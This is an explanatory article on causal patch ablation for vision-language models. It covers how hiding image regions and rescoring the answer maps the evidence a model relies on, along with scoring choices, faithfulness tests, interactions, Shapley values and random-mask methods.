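# Causal patch ablation for locating the image regions that decide a vision-language model's answer

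## How a vision-language model reads an image, and what makes a region decisive

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes an image and text as input and produces text. People ask these models about photographs, X-rays, scanned documents and screenshots, but the text they get back doesn't show which part of the image it came from. Patch ablation is one way to find out. The experimenter hides one square of the image, runs the model again on the same question and records how much the answer changes. Repeating this for every square in a grid produces a map of the regions the answer depends on.

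Clinicians and auditors want such a map to check a model's answers. *AnswerMap* (2026), which proposes its own mapping method, gives the examples of a radiologist reading a machine-written report and an auditor checking a claim. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, describe how this check can mislead. When a model reports an enlarged heart and a heatmap highlights the heart, the doctor feels reassured whether or not those pixels affected the answer. Researchers also use the map to study model errors. Xing, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?*, show an open model, LLaVA-1.5, miscounting objects while focused on the right region and counting correctly while focused on an irrelevant one. Accuracy figures don't reveal the second problem, which the researchers warn can lead to failures on new images.

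### From pixels to the first word of the answer

A photograph shows a street with a bus stop. The sign on the pole has the number 47 on it, and the question is "Does the number 47 bus stop here?" LLaVA-1.5 is a convenient model to follow because its design is simple and *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes the whole path from image to answer.

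The software crops the photograph to a square, resizes it and cuts it into a 24-by-24 grid of 576 patches. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (Du, Nian and colleagues, 2026) gives an image size of 336 by 336 pixels for a related model with the same number of tokens. At that size, each patch is 14 pixels square. If the face of the sign is 28 pixels square and lines up with the grid, it fills four patches, with the 4 in the left pair and the 7 in the right pair.

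A vision encoder turns every patch into a vector. LLaVA's encoder is CLIP, which was trained to give matching images and captions similar vectors. The encoder is a transformer network, and it uses an operation called attention to update the vector at one position with a weighted mix of the vectors at others. The encoder's final vector for the 4 may therefore contain information about the 7 beside it, or about the pole and the kerb.

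A small network called the connector then converts each vector into the format the language model takes as input. The resulting visual tokens come before the question's tokens in a single sequence, which the language model processes as it would a sentence, although the visual tokens match no word in its vocabulary. At each layer, a position can use information from the positions before it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token it could write next. If "Yes" has the highest probability, it becomes the first answer token.

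Ablation tracks changes in an answer score, which is usually better computed from these probabilities than from the printed word. For the bus stop, a natural choice is log p("Yes") − log p("No"), which can show that the evidence has weakened long before the answer flips. Du and colleagues use a similar margin between two colour names. Longer answers can include tokens that depend little on the image. Xing and colleagues found that when LLaVA-1.5 names Leonardo da Vinci as the painter of a picture, the later fragments of the name are about as probable with the picture blurred as with it sharp, because the earlier words already imply them. They therefore add up log-probabilities only over the tokens that depend on the image.

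Information about the sign seems to stay mostly in the sign's own tokens, even after the encoder's mixing. Neo and colleagues took 4,318 photographs, each containing an object that filled about 2–4% of the picture, and replaced chosen visual tokens with an average token. When they replaced the object's tokens and their immediate neighbours, 33 tokens on average, LLaVA-1.5 lost 87% of its correct answers to questions such as "What is on the bed?" It lost none when they replaced 40 random tokens. Replacing the object's tokens alone made it lose only 33%, so a good deal of the information had spread to neighbouring tokens. These figures do not show how often objects matter in general, because the selection kept only photographs in which covering the object with noise already made the model answer wrongly. In a further experiment on the same kind of question, Neo and colleagues blocked attention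 from the object's tokens to the final position. This did the most damage in the middle-to-late layers and had no effect in the early ones.

Newer models process images in ways that complicate ablation. In Qwen3-VL, the connector compresses each two-by-two block of encoder vectors into a single visual token (Qwen, 2025). The entire bus sign could end up in one token, and no experiment on tokens could then separate the 4 from the 7. The model also takes features from three intermediate levels of the encoder and adds them to the first three layers of the language model, a design called DeepStack, so the image enters more than once. Du and colleagues tested which entry affects the answer by recolouring one object in a photograph at only some of the entries. In the original DeepStack model, 63% of answers about the object changed when only the later entries received the new colour, against 5%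 when only the first entry did. In the 8B and 32B versions of Qwen3-VL, recolouring only the first entry changed 65–74% of answers, and recolouring only the later ones changed none. Deleting tokens at the first entry alone may therefore leave the object visible to the model through another entry. Covering pixels avoids this problem, because every entry derives from the same covered picture.

### Two senses of "decisive"

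The bus sign can be decisive by being necessary or sufficient for the model's answer. A region is necessary if the model no longer gives that answer when the experimenter hides only that region, and sufficient if the model still gives it when the experimenter shows only that region. Let V be the set of all patches, and let s(A) be the answer score when the model sees the patches in set A and some fill, such as grey, covers the others. Region R is necessary to the extent that s(V) − s(V without R) is large, and sufficient to the extent that s(R) stays close to s(V).

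A second photograph helps separate the two. It shows the same stop, but now with a bus there that has 47 on its front. The table gives expected results, not measurements, for a model that answers by reading the digits.

| Photograph | Region | Region hidden | Only region shown | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign only | Whole sign | Answer fails | Answer survives | Necessary and sufficient |
| Sign only | The 4 | Answer fails | Answer fails | Necessary only |
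| Sign and bus | Whole sign | Answer survives | Answer survives | Sufficient only |
| Either | A parked car | Answer survives | Answer fails | Neither |

The two digits work like an AND gate and the two copies of the number like an OR gate. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use these gates to explain the same asymmetry among components inside a network. Breaking one component at a time reveals both halves of an AND but neither half of an OR, and restoring one at a time does the opposite. Among image methods, standard occlusion measures necessity, while *AnswerMap*, which shows the model one strip of the picture at a time, measures sufficiency. EAGLE, the method Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) present in *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On*, combines the two. For each token of the answer, it adds the token's probability given a region alone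 to one minus its probability given the rest of the image, and it looks for regions that maximise the sum over all the tokens.

An answer may also have no decisive region. A model that says "Yes" to most questions of this form will still say "Yes" about the bus stop when the whole photograph is greyed out. Xing and colleagues measured how common this is by blurring entire images. On MMVP, a benchmark built from differing images that CLIP encodes similarly, the probability of LLaVA-1.5's answer fell by less than 30% in a quarter of the cases. A map drawn for one of those answers would mostly show noise, so it makes sense to run the model on the blank image first.

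### Two ways to make a map

One family of methods changes the input and reruns the model. It includes patch ablation and methods that hide many patches at random and average the results. These methods need no access to the model's internals, as long as the operator exposes the answer probabilities, and every score they produce is an observed change in the output. However, they require many forward passes (runs of the model on one input). An 8-by-8 occlusion map takes 65, one for the intact image and one for each hidden square.

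The other family, internal read-outs, computes a map from quantities inside the network, such as attention weights or gradients, in one or a few passes and without hiding any of the image. This is possible because each visual token keeps a spatial link to its patch (Berger, Chechik and Dalal, 2026, *Look Where You Say You're Looking*), so a number attached to a token has a place on the image. These methods require the model's weights, so an outside auditor can't use them on most commercial systems. The method of Xing and colleagues combines the two families by covering parts of the image but using gradients to choose which parts.

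Patch ablation is different from activation patching, in which "to patch" means to overwrite. As Heimersheim and Nanda describe it, activation patching involves saving the model's internal states from a run on one input, copying some of them into a run on a second input, and checking whether the output changes. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) applies this to a picture of a blue banana and a picture of a yellow one. Copying the hidden states at every token position in a chosen layer changed 60–84% of the answers from what the picture showed to what bananas usually look like. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) copies only the states of the image tokens. Activation patching compares two inputs to locate the layers and positions that carry the difference between them, whereas patch ablation removes part of one image and measures the effect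 on the answer. The token experiment of Neo and colleagues works inside the model, but it is patch ablation in this sense because it replaces what it removes with an average rather than with states from a second picture.

### Faithfulness, and how to test for it

A map of either kind can be wrong about the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's faithfulness (how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning) from its plausibility (how convincing people find it). A map with a bright spot on the bus sign is plausible, but it is unfaithful if the model was going to say "Yes" regardless. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, and give the example of a judge who believes such an explanation shows why a model predicts that a defendant will reoffend.

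Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not rely on human judgement, since people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Boxes drawn by people are unsuitable for a related reason. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, imagine a classifier that recognises a car partly by the road beneath it. A faithful map would highlight the road, so it would score worse when compared with the outline of the car. Berger and colleagues find that several current VLMs put disproportionate attention on the border of the image, while people mark regions nearer the centre. This difference makes the attention maps look odd, but it does not settle whether they are faithful. Sadanandan and Behzadan compare heatmaps with both radiologists' outlines and the results of occlusion. By Jacovi and Goldberg's standard,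 only the comparison with occlusion bears on faithfulness.

Nobody can observe the reasoning directly, so researchers use proxies. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cautions that their results can vary across tasks and models. For images, the usual proxies are the deletion and insertion tests, which Petsiuk and colleagues introduced. Both start from a map's ranking of the parts of the image.

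- In the deletion test, the experimenter removes the parts from the most important down, and plots the answer probability against the fraction removed. If the map is right the probability collapses early, so a small area under the curve is good.
- In the insertion test, the experimenter starts from an image without usable content and restores the parts in the same order. The probability should climb early, so a large area is good.

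For the photograph with the sign alone, a good map ranks the four sign patches first. They make up 0.7% of the 576 patches, so the deletion curve drops almost at once. But it drops only to the probability the model gives "Yes" with no sign in view, perhaps 0.5, so even a perfect map might have a deletion area of 0.5. An area is therefore informative mainly when compared with that of another map, or of a random order, on the same model and questions. For example, in Chen and colleagues' tests on Qwen2.5-VL 7B, EAGLE's deletion area was 0.46 on image captions and 0.70 on MMVP. This does not necessarily mean its maps were worse on MMVP, because the MMVP area fell to 0.37 when they scored only the tokens most sensitive to the image. The gradient-based method LLaVA-CAM got 0.55, 0.75 and 0.48 under the same three conditions. EAGLE has an advantage in this comparison because it searches for its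 ranking using nearly the same quantity that the tests measure.

The photograph with the bus shows how the two tests can disagree. Suppose a map ranks the sign first and the number on the bus last. Under deletion, the model keeps its answer until the very end, so the map scores terribly. Under insertion, the model recovers the answer within the first four patches. The choice of fill also matters. Petsiuk and colleagues delete to a constant colour because a good classifier can reconstruct a small blurred region from its surroundings. They insert into a blurred image because a classifier can mistake an oval piece of picture on a blank canvas for a balloon. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion because it begins near a real image, while insertion begins far from one, and adds that insertion tends to reward maps that are more spread out.

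Advocates of ablation argue that only changing the input can show what an answer depended on. They can cite Sadanandan and Behzadan, who found no VLM in their audit that both used the image and attended to the regions whose occlusion changed its answer. Others prefer internal read-outs because a map from one pass can often find the right region with a small fraction of the compute. They add that a photograph with a grey square in it is a strange input, so the model's reaction to it may be poor evidence of how it handled the original.

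## The case for patch ablation: hide a region and measure the answer

Patch ablation requires few assumptions because only one part of the picture differs between two runs of the model. Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus introduced the procedure in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) for classifiers, which are networks that sort photographs into a fixed list of classes. They wanted to know whether a classifier was recognising the object itself or relying on its surroundings, so they covered different parts of the photograph with a grey square and monitored the output. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes moving the square in fixed steps from left to right and top to bottom, and making a heat map from the resulting changes in the output.

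A classifier has one score per class, so it is obvious which number to track. A VLM writes text, and the experimenter has to decide which number will stand for the answer. Otherwise the procedure has hardly changed:

1. Choose a grid, which cuts the image into N patches, and a fill.
2. Run the model on the full image and keep its answer.
3. Compute the answer score on the full image.
4. Cover one patch with the fill, leave the question alone, and score the same answer again.
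5. Restore that patch, cover the next one, and continue until every patch has had its turn.
6. Colour each patch according to the change in the score.

With V for the set of all patches and s for the answer score, as before, the effect of patch i is

effect(i) = s(V) − s(V without i).

A positive effect means that hiding the patch reduced support for the answer. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues, 2026) gives the same formula for classifiers, but replaces s with the class's logit, which is its raw score before conversion to a probability. The whole map takes N + 1 forward passes, or 65 for an 8-by-8 grid and 257 for a 16-by-16 grid.

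### A worked example

Suppose someone has taped a notice reading "Stop closed" to the bus stop pole. The question is still "Does the number 47 bus stop here?", and the score is the margin log p("Yes") − log p("No"). On the full image the margin is 3.0, so the model gives "Yes" about 20 times the probability of "No". A 3-by-3 grid takes ten passes, one on the full image and one with each of the nine patches hidden. The table, which uses invented numbers, lists the margin with each patch hidden, followed by that patch's effect.

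| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | Sky: 3.0, effect 0.0 | Sign: −0.2, effect +3.2 | Tree: 2.9, effect +0.1 |
| Middle | Shop front: 2.8, effect +0.2 | Notice: 4.4, effect −1.4 | Parked car: 3.1, effect −0.1 |
| Bottom | Pavement: 3.0, effect 0.0 | Bus bay marking: 2.4, effect +0.6 | Road: 2.9, effect +0.1 |

Hiding the sign lowers the margin below zero, so the answer changes to "No". Hiding the bus bay marking weakens the "Yes" a little. Hiding the notice strengthens the "Yes", because the notice was evidence against it.

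A signed map distinguishes regions that supported the answer from those that counted against it, so it would show the sign and the notice in opposite colours. An absolute map ranks regions by how much they affect the score in either direction, which puts the sign first, the notice second and the bus bay third. The two maps give different orders for a deletion test. An experimenter following the absolute map would remove the notice second, and the score would go up. This looks like a failure of the map, although the model did react to the notice.

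The choice between signed and absolute effects can also change a study's main results. Sadanandan and Behzadan record the signed change in margin for each of 256 patches of a chest X-ray and compare the resulting map with the model's attention. For MedGemma-4B, a medical VLM, the rank correlation was −0.10 with signed effects and −0.26 with absolute effects.

Some maps show the score itself instead of the difference. *Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* (2017) warns that each region's colour then represents the score with that region hidden, so the important regions are the ones with low scores. It also describes a second picture, which labels each region with the class the network predicts when that region is hidden. A VLM map could label each region with the new answer in the same way, as well as showing how much the model's confidence drops.

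### Which number to track

For a yes/no question, the advantage of the margin over the log-probability of "Yes" alone is that it doesn't change when both answers become less probable by the same factor. Suppose that hiding a patch makes the model more likely to open its reply with "The", which halves the probability of "Yes" from 0.80 to 0.40 and that of "No" from 0.10 to 0.05. The log-probability of "Yes" falls by 0.69, but the margin stays the same because "Yes" is still eight times as probable as "No". The first-token log-probability remains useful when a question has a one-word answer and no natural alternative, such as "What colour is the bus?" Even then, the experimenter can build a margin using the second most probable answer on the full image as the alternative.

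Plain probabilities work badly when the model is confident. *AnswerMap* objects to standard occlusion partly because, with only one cell missing, each score is a difference between two near-certain answers. If hiding a patch lowers the margin from 6 to 4, "Yes" falls from 0.998 to 0.982 of the combined probability of "Yes" and "No", which would hardly show on a map. If the margin falls from 1 to −1, also a drop of 2, the share of "Yes" falls from 0.73 to 0.27. Tracking the margin treats the two drops alike, which partly answers the objection. It does not help when the rest of the image makes up for the hidden cell, because then the margin doesn't move either.

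The crudest score is whether the answer changed. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) uses it for whole findings. On 276 X-rays with a single marked box, masking the box changed 37.6% of Gemma-4-26B's answers and 13.3% of Qwen3-VL-32B's. This score is easy to understand and doesn't require access to probabilities, but it loses most of the information when used to map single patches. In the bus stop example, the map would show only the sign, because masking any other patch doesn't bring the margin below zero.

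#### Long answers

A model that answers in sentences might word its reply differently under every mask, and the experimenter would have to judge whether "It does" and "Yes, the 47 stops here" are the same answer. *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026) avoids this by keeping the original answer fixed and scoring it again under each mask. For each mask, the software appends the answer to the question and runs the model once. A language model computes next-token probabilities at every position in its input, so this one pass gives the probability of each answer token given the tokens before it. The sum of the logarithms of these probabilities is the log-probability of the whole answer. According to the paper, fixing the answer isolates each region's effect on what the model actually said and avoids sampling noise, while requiring only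 one pass per region. This method doesn't show what the model would have answered instead, so regenerating the answer is a good follow-up for the few patches with the largest effects.

The same idea works for text. In *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026) score a word of the prompt by the log of the ratio between the probability of a fixed response given the full prompt and its probability when that word is unknown. They average over all the tokens that could have stood in the word's place, weighted by their probability, rather than deleting the word. Image experiments need a fill because image patches, unlike tokens, don't come from a finite vocabulary that can be averaged over.

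Adding up every token brings back the problem of the Leonardo da Vinci example, where the earlier words already implied the later ones. Xing and colleagues find the tokens that do depend on the image by running the fixed answer twice, once with the image I and once with a fully blurred version Ĩ. For the token in position t, they compute the log-likelihood ratio

LLR(t) = log P(token t | earlier tokens, I, question) − log P(token t | earlier tokens, Ĩ, question).

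They keep the tokens whose ratio exceeds a threshold, leave out the first token, and use the summed log-probability of the kept tokens as the answer score. Suppose the question is "Which bus stops here?" and the model answers "The number 47 bus stops here." With invented probabilities, the calculation looks like this:

| Token | Probability with photograph | Probability with blurred photograph | LLR |
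|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| number | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| 47 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 3.81 |
| bus | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| stops | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| here | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |

With a threshold of 0.5, only "The" and "47" pass, and the first-token rule removes "The". Xing and colleagues include that rule because the opening token often loses probability under blur only because it sets the sentence's structure. The experimenter then tracks log P("47") while removing patches.

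The rule works poorly for yes/no questions. If the answer is "Yes, the number 47 bus stops here", the selection drops "Yes" and may also drop "47", because the question already contains that number and the model can repeat it without using the image. If no tokens are left to score, the first-token margin is the better choice.

The benefit of the selection is less clear. Xing and colleagues compared it with using the log-probability of the whole answer and with using keywords picked out by tagging software, in deletion and insertion tests on LLaVA-1.5. On MMVP, the deletion area (lower is better) was 0.366 with selected tokens, 0.403 with the whole answer and 0.367 with keywords. On MMStar, a second set of questions, the whole answer did slightly better than selected tokens on deletion, 0.286 against 0.292, but worse on insertion, 0.906 against 0.953. On a third set, the two were about level.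 These tests used the researchers' own gradient-optimised masks rather than single-patch ablation. The selection seems a sensible default for long answers, but the evidence doesn't suggest that a map made without it would be badly wrong.

### Scoring an internal feature instead

Some occlusion maps track activity inside the network rather than its output. Zeiler and Fergus also monitored the activity of feature maps, which dropped strongly when the grey square covered the part of the picture that the feature appeared to respond to. This was the right measurement because they were asking what the feature detects.

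The robotics paper *CondenseVLA* (Hong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) shows how the two kinds of map can look alike and mean different things. It describes a robot controller in which a VLM turns each camera frame into a vector and a separate decoder turns vectors into movements. To make their occlusion maps, the researchers slide a patch over the frame, recompute the vector, and score each position by 1 − cos(f, f′), where f is the original vector and f′ is the one from the covered frame. The score is zero when covering that position leaves the vector's direction unchanged. In a task where the robot puts an aubergine in a basket, the maps highlight the aubergine, the basket and the area where they make contact.

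A map like this doesn't show whether a change in the vector's direction made the movement more or less likely, so the equivalent of the "Stop closed" notice would look the same as the equivalent of the bus sign. The change may also never affect the robot's arm, because the decoder receives information from as many as 20 earlier frames as well as the current one, and its output may not depend on every part of the vector. Hong and colleagues state that their maps measure the sensitivity of the representation, not changes in predicted actions. They also rescale each map separately, so the most sensitive region always gets the brightest colour, even in a frame where covering any region had little effect. Finding out what decided the movement would require running the decoder on the covered frames too and comparing the movements. For a VLM, the equivalent is to run every pass through to the answer.

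### How fine a grid

A finer grid gives more detail and costs more, since the number of patches grows with the square of the number of rows. For an image 336 pixels wide and high:

| Grid | Patch width | Forward passes |
|---|---|---|
| 8 by 8 | 42 pixels | 65 |
| 16 by 16 | 21 pixels | 257 |
| 24 by 24 | 14 pixels | 577 |
| Single pixels | 1 pixel | 112,897 |

Stefani and colleagues note that testing pixels one by one can take several hours per image, and that researchers usually cover small blocks instead. This divides the computation by the block's area in pixels and makes the map correspondingly coarser.

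Small patches take more compute, and each one may also hide too little to change the answer. A bus sign 28 pixels wide can fit inside one cell of the 8-by-8 grid. Hiding that cell removes the whole number, so the effect is large, but the map can't separate the sign from the pole and sky around it. Hiding a 14-pixel patch removes only half a digit, and the model may still read the rest. With one-pixel patches, every effect on the map could be close to zero even though the model's answer depends entirely on the sign.

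Rounding limits how small an effect patch ablation can detect. *AnswerMap*, for example, runs its models in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that many laboratories use to save memory. In that format, the representable numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. If the software stores logits of that size in bfloat16, an effect of 0.1 may be only rounding error, and the effects of the tree, the road and the parked car in the worked example would all be in doubt. One precaution is to hide a few patches that can't matter, such as empty sky, and treat effects of the same size elsewhere as noise.

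Many experimenters choose the patch size to match the model's own grid. Sadanandan and Behzadan used a 16 by 16 grid for MedGemma because the model represents an image with 256 visual tokens. They used 8 by 8 for Qwen3-VL to save memory, and they acknowledge that the maps may partly miss signs of disease smaller than a patch. On an X-ray, a small fracture could fill only a fraction of a patch, so the model might have used it even if the map looks empty.

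Grid lines can also cut an object in two, so that neither half has much effect on its own. Zeiler and Fergus's moving square can avoid this by advancing less than its own width at each step. A 42-pixel square that moves 21 pixels at a time has 15 positions in each direction on a 336-pixel image, which makes 226 passes with the full image included. A 16-by-16 grid needs more passes, even though each square covers four times the area of a grid cell. The experimenter then averages the overlapping effects at each pixel, as Hong and colleagues do with their feature scores. The resulting map is smoother than one from separate patches, but the size of the square still limits its real resolution.

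### What the defenders claim

The main argument for patch ablation is that each value on the map is the result of an intervention. If the software is deterministic, running the model twice on the same image gives the same score, so any difference between the scores for the full and covered images must come from the pixels that changed. Those pixels now contain the fill, which can have effects of its own. An attention weight has no such link to the answer, because later layers may not have used the information it let through.

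An ablation map can also come out empty, which helps detect when a model isn't using the picture. Sadanandan and Behzadan found that LLaVA-RAD, a VLM for chest X-rays, gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time, and covering patches had very little effect. Its attention map still has a brightest region, because attention weights are shares of a fixed total and some position always gets the largest share. Someone who saw only the attention map couldn't tell that the model was answering from the question alone. Rescaling every ablation map to the same range of colours removes this advantage, so each map should include the size of its largest effect.

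Defenders can also cite a test on a closed model. *AnswerMap* ran its own probe on GPT-6-sol using only first-token log-probabilities from the model's API, and single-patch occlusion with a yes/no margin needs nothing more. However, Shilpika and colleagues point out that log-probabilities are easy to get from a model running locally, but not from one behind a chatbot or a vendor's API. If an interface reports probabilities only for words the model generates itself, an experimenter can compute a margin but can't rescore a fixed sentence. If it returns only text, the experimenter can still count changed answers, or estimate the probabilities by asking the same question many times, which multiplies the number of queries.

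Covering pixels also doesn't depend on how the model is built, as we saw with DeepStack. Some models cut a large image into tiles, merge tokens or combine several vision encoders, and anyone making a map from internal quantities has to trace them back through these steps to locations in the image. Xing and colleagues could not apply two of their comparison methods to Cambrian, a VLM with several encoders that are not all transformers. A grey square's location in the input image is already known, so an auditor can run the same test on unrelated models and compare the results.

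The last claim is that others can check the map by repeating the intervention. *AnswerMap* did this for occlusion, one of its baselines, with a one-step version of the deletion test. The researchers made 8-by-8 occlusion maps for Qwen3-VL-4B, greyed out the eight highest cells together, and asked the question again. On TextVQA, which asks about text in photographs, this changed 48.8% of the answers that had been correct, against 8.2% for eight random cells. Blurring the cells instead gave 49.0% and 8.7%. On GQA, which asks about objects and their relations, the gap was smaller, at 18.2% against 4.5%.

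Occlusion has the same kind of advantage here as EAGLE had in its deletion tests, although the check isn't fully circular, since the map measured each cell alone and the check removed eight at once. *AnswerMap* also includes a test that hides nothing, in which the researchers asked the model to point at an object and recorded which cell of the map it pointed to. The occlusion map ranked that cell above a random one about 65% of the time, a much weaker result given that chance would give 50%. Pointing at an object may not be the same as depending on it, but the figure is a reason not to treat the map as a precise locator.

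The chest radiography study includes a similar check for whole regions. After masking the marked box, the researchers put a mask of the same size elsewhere on the X-ray. For the general and medical VLMs that used the image, 90–97% of answers stayed the same when the mask was in the corner farthest from the box, and 85–90% stayed the same when it was at an anatomically matched position. Masking therefore changed some answers even outside the marked box. Without such controls, all of these changes would appear on a map as effects of the region's content.

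### What one map covers

Even when every step goes well, the result applies only to one model, image, question and fill. If the question about the bus stop were "Is this stop in use?", the notice would probably have the largest effect and the sign very little. Results can differ just as much between models. In the chest radiography study, masking the box marking an enlarged heart changed 35.1% of MedGemma-1.5-4B's answers and 3.0% of Qwen3-VL-32B's. Describing how a model generally behaves therefore requires maps for many images, and not every image yields a usable one. Xing and colleagues kept only questions where every compared model's answer clearly depended on the picture, which left 35% of MMVP and 47% of MMStar.

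The map also shows which region affects the answer, but not why. A grey square over the bus sign hides the digits, but it also hides the sign's colour and shape, and even that there is a sign. A model that answers "Yes" whenever the image contains a bus sign would produce much the same map as one that reads the number. To tell them apart, the experimenter could change the 47 to 41 and leave the rest of the sign alone, in which case the first model would still answer "Yes".

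Answers about absence are harder still. If the question is "Is there a bicycle in the picture?" and the model correctly says "No", it may have used every part of the photograph to reach that answer. Greying out any one patch doesn't add a bicycle, so the score hardly moves and the map is blank. The map would also be blank if the model had ignored the photograph. Blurring the whole image might not separate the two cases either, because a picture with nothing recognisable in it also shows no bicycle. A better test is to paste in a bicycle and check that the answer changes.

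## Why patches must also be tested in combination

A single-patch map can also be blank because the photograph contains the same evidence twice. Suppose the bus stop has two signs with the number 47, one on the pole and one on the shelter. The question is "Which bus stops here?" and the score is the probability the model gives to "47". In this invented example, the score is 0.95 with both signs visible, 0.94 with only one visible and 0.10 with neither. Single-patch ablation never hides both signs at once, so it gives each sign an effect of 0.01, although hiding both lowers the score by 0.85.

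A pass on a blank image would reveal that the answer depends on the picture, but not where the evidence is.

Suppose the grid puts the 4 and the 7 in separate patches in the photograph with a single sign. The model needs both digits. Its score is 0.90 with both visible, 0.12 with only one and 0.10 with neither. Hiding either digit alone lowers the score by 0.78, so the two effects on the map add up to 1.56, but hiding both lowers it by only 0.80. The map marks the right patches this time, but the sum of their separate effects overstates their combined effect. If another object filled one patch and hiding it also lowered the score by 0.80, adding up effects by object would make the sign seem nearly twice as important as it is.

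### Interactions and Shapley values

The pairwise interaction measures how far two patches depart from simple addition:

interaction(i, j) = s(V) − s(V without i) − s(V without j) + s(V without i and j).

The interaction equals the sum of the separate effects minus the joint effect. It is 0.02 − 0.85 = −0.83 for the signs and 1.56 − 0.80 = +0.76 for the digits. A negative interaction means the patches can substitute for each other, and a positive one means the answer depends on having them together.

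The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, divides the joint effect between the patches. All patches start hidden and are revealed one at a time. A patch's Shapley value is the average rise in the score when it is revealed, taken over all possible orders. Whichever sign is revealed first raises the score by 0.84 and the other adds 0.01, so each sign gets (0.84 + 0.01)/2 = 0.425. The first digit revealed adds 0.02 and the second adds 0.78, so each digit gets 0.40.

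| | Two signs | Two digits |
|---|---|---|
| Score with both visible | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Score with one visible | 0.94 | 0.12 |
| Score with neither visible | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Effect of hiding one | 0.01 | 0.78 |
| Effect of hiding both | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Interaction | −0.83 | +0.76 |
| Shapley value of each | 0.425 | 0.40 |

Shapley values give the right totals, 0.85 for the signs and 0.80 for the digits. But they are almost the same in these two opposite cases, whereas the interaction distinguishes them. From the Shapley values alone, a reader would expect a score of about 0.5 with one patch of the pair visible, but the actual scores are 0.94 for a sign and 0.12 for a digit.

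Interactions also depend on the scale of the score. Suppose the probability is 0.9 with two patches visible, 0.3 with either one alone and 0.1 with neither. The interaction is +0.4 in probabilities but zero in log-probabilities, because each patch triples the probability whether or not the other is visible. The interaction is negative for the signs and positive for the digits on both scales, but a weak interaction may appear only because of the scale chosen.

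### What testing every combination would cost

An 8-by-8 grid has 64 patches and 64 × 63 / 2 = 2,016 pairs. Running the model on the full image, then with each patch and each pair ablated, takes 2,081 forward passes, 32 times as many as the single-patch map. A 16-by-16 grid has 32,640 pairs.

Testing pairs isn't enough either. If the photograph contains a third sign, hiding any two leaves one readable, so hiding a pair appears to have no effect. The 8-by-8 grid has 41,664 triples and 2^64 subsets in all, about 1.8 × 10^19. At a thousand passes per second, testing every subset would take roughly 585 million years. Computing exact Shapley values requires every subset, so in practice researchers test a selection, and their methods differ in how they choose it.

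### Hiding a whole object

The simplest approach is to hide every patch of an object at once, as Neo and colleagues did in their 2024 token experiment on LLaVA-1.5. They located each object using the annotations of a public photograph collection and computed the average token from 50,000 other images.

The open questions, such as "What is on the bed?", covered 100 hand-picked images. In a second test, the model had to mention the object in a free description, and in a third it had to say whether the object was there. The table gives the percentage of correct answers lost in each test.

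| Tokens replaced | Average number | Description | Yes/no | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 12.6 | 33 | 15 | 33 |
| Object and adjacent tokens | 33.4 | 72 | 51 | 87 |
| Object and two rings of neighbours | 60 | 77 | 64 | 92 |
| Register tokens | 3.1 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Highest integrated gradients | 40 | 49 | 36 | 50 |
| Random | 40 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Random | 250 | 24 | 0 | 17 |

Register tokens are background tokens with unusually large vectors, which earlier research suggested might store information about the whole image. Replacing them had little effect, although there were only about three per image. Integrated gradients, an internal read-out, scores each token by adding up gradients as the input changes from a baseline to the real image. Replacing the 40 tokens it ranked highest had less effect than replacing the 33 on and around the object. Neo and colleagues computed that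 ranking for the answer "Yes" to the yes/no question, so it may have been less suited to the other two tests, but replacing its top tokens had less effect on the yes/no question too.

The last row illustrates redundancy within an object. Replacing 250 of the 576 tokens at random removes 43% of the image, yet the model still answers most questions correctly, probably because more than half of the object's tokens remain and these are usually enough.

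Hiding whole objects takes one pass per object, but the experimenter must already know which regions to test. It also misses redundancy between objects, as hiding one whole bus sign still lowers the answer's score by only 0.01. Neo and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping only photographs with a single instance of the object. When there are two candidate regions, four passes (both visible, each hidden in turn, both hidden) give the exact interaction between them, but finding the candidates is harder.

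### Averaging over random masks

RISE, the method of Petsiuk and colleagues, needs no candidates. It hides many parts of the image at once, in a different random arrangement each time:

1. Draw a small grid and make each cell visible or hidden at random.
2. Enlarge the grid to the size of the image, with soft edges, and shift it by a random amount so that the cell borders fall in different places.
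3. Multiply the image by this mask and run the model.
4. Repeat with many masks.
5. Give each pixel the average score over all the masks, with each mask weighted by how visible it left that pixel.

Suppose every patch is visible half the time. When the pole sign is visible, the shelter sign is visible in half of the masks, so the average score is (0.95 + 0.94)/2 = 0.945. When the pole sign is hidden, the average is (0.94 + 0.10)/2 = 0.52. The difference of 0.425 now reveals the signs' effect despite their redundancy. For a digit, the averages are 0.51 and 0.11, a difference of 0.40. When only two patches matter, these differences equal the Shapley values and share their weakness, which is that redundant patches look like patches that are needed together.

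The averages are also noisy, because the other patches change along with the one of interest. In the two-sign photograph, the standard error of the difference is about 0.07 after 100 masks and 0.02 after 1,000. This is precise enough to find the signs, but measuring a small effect with a standard error of 0.01 would take about 5,300 masks.

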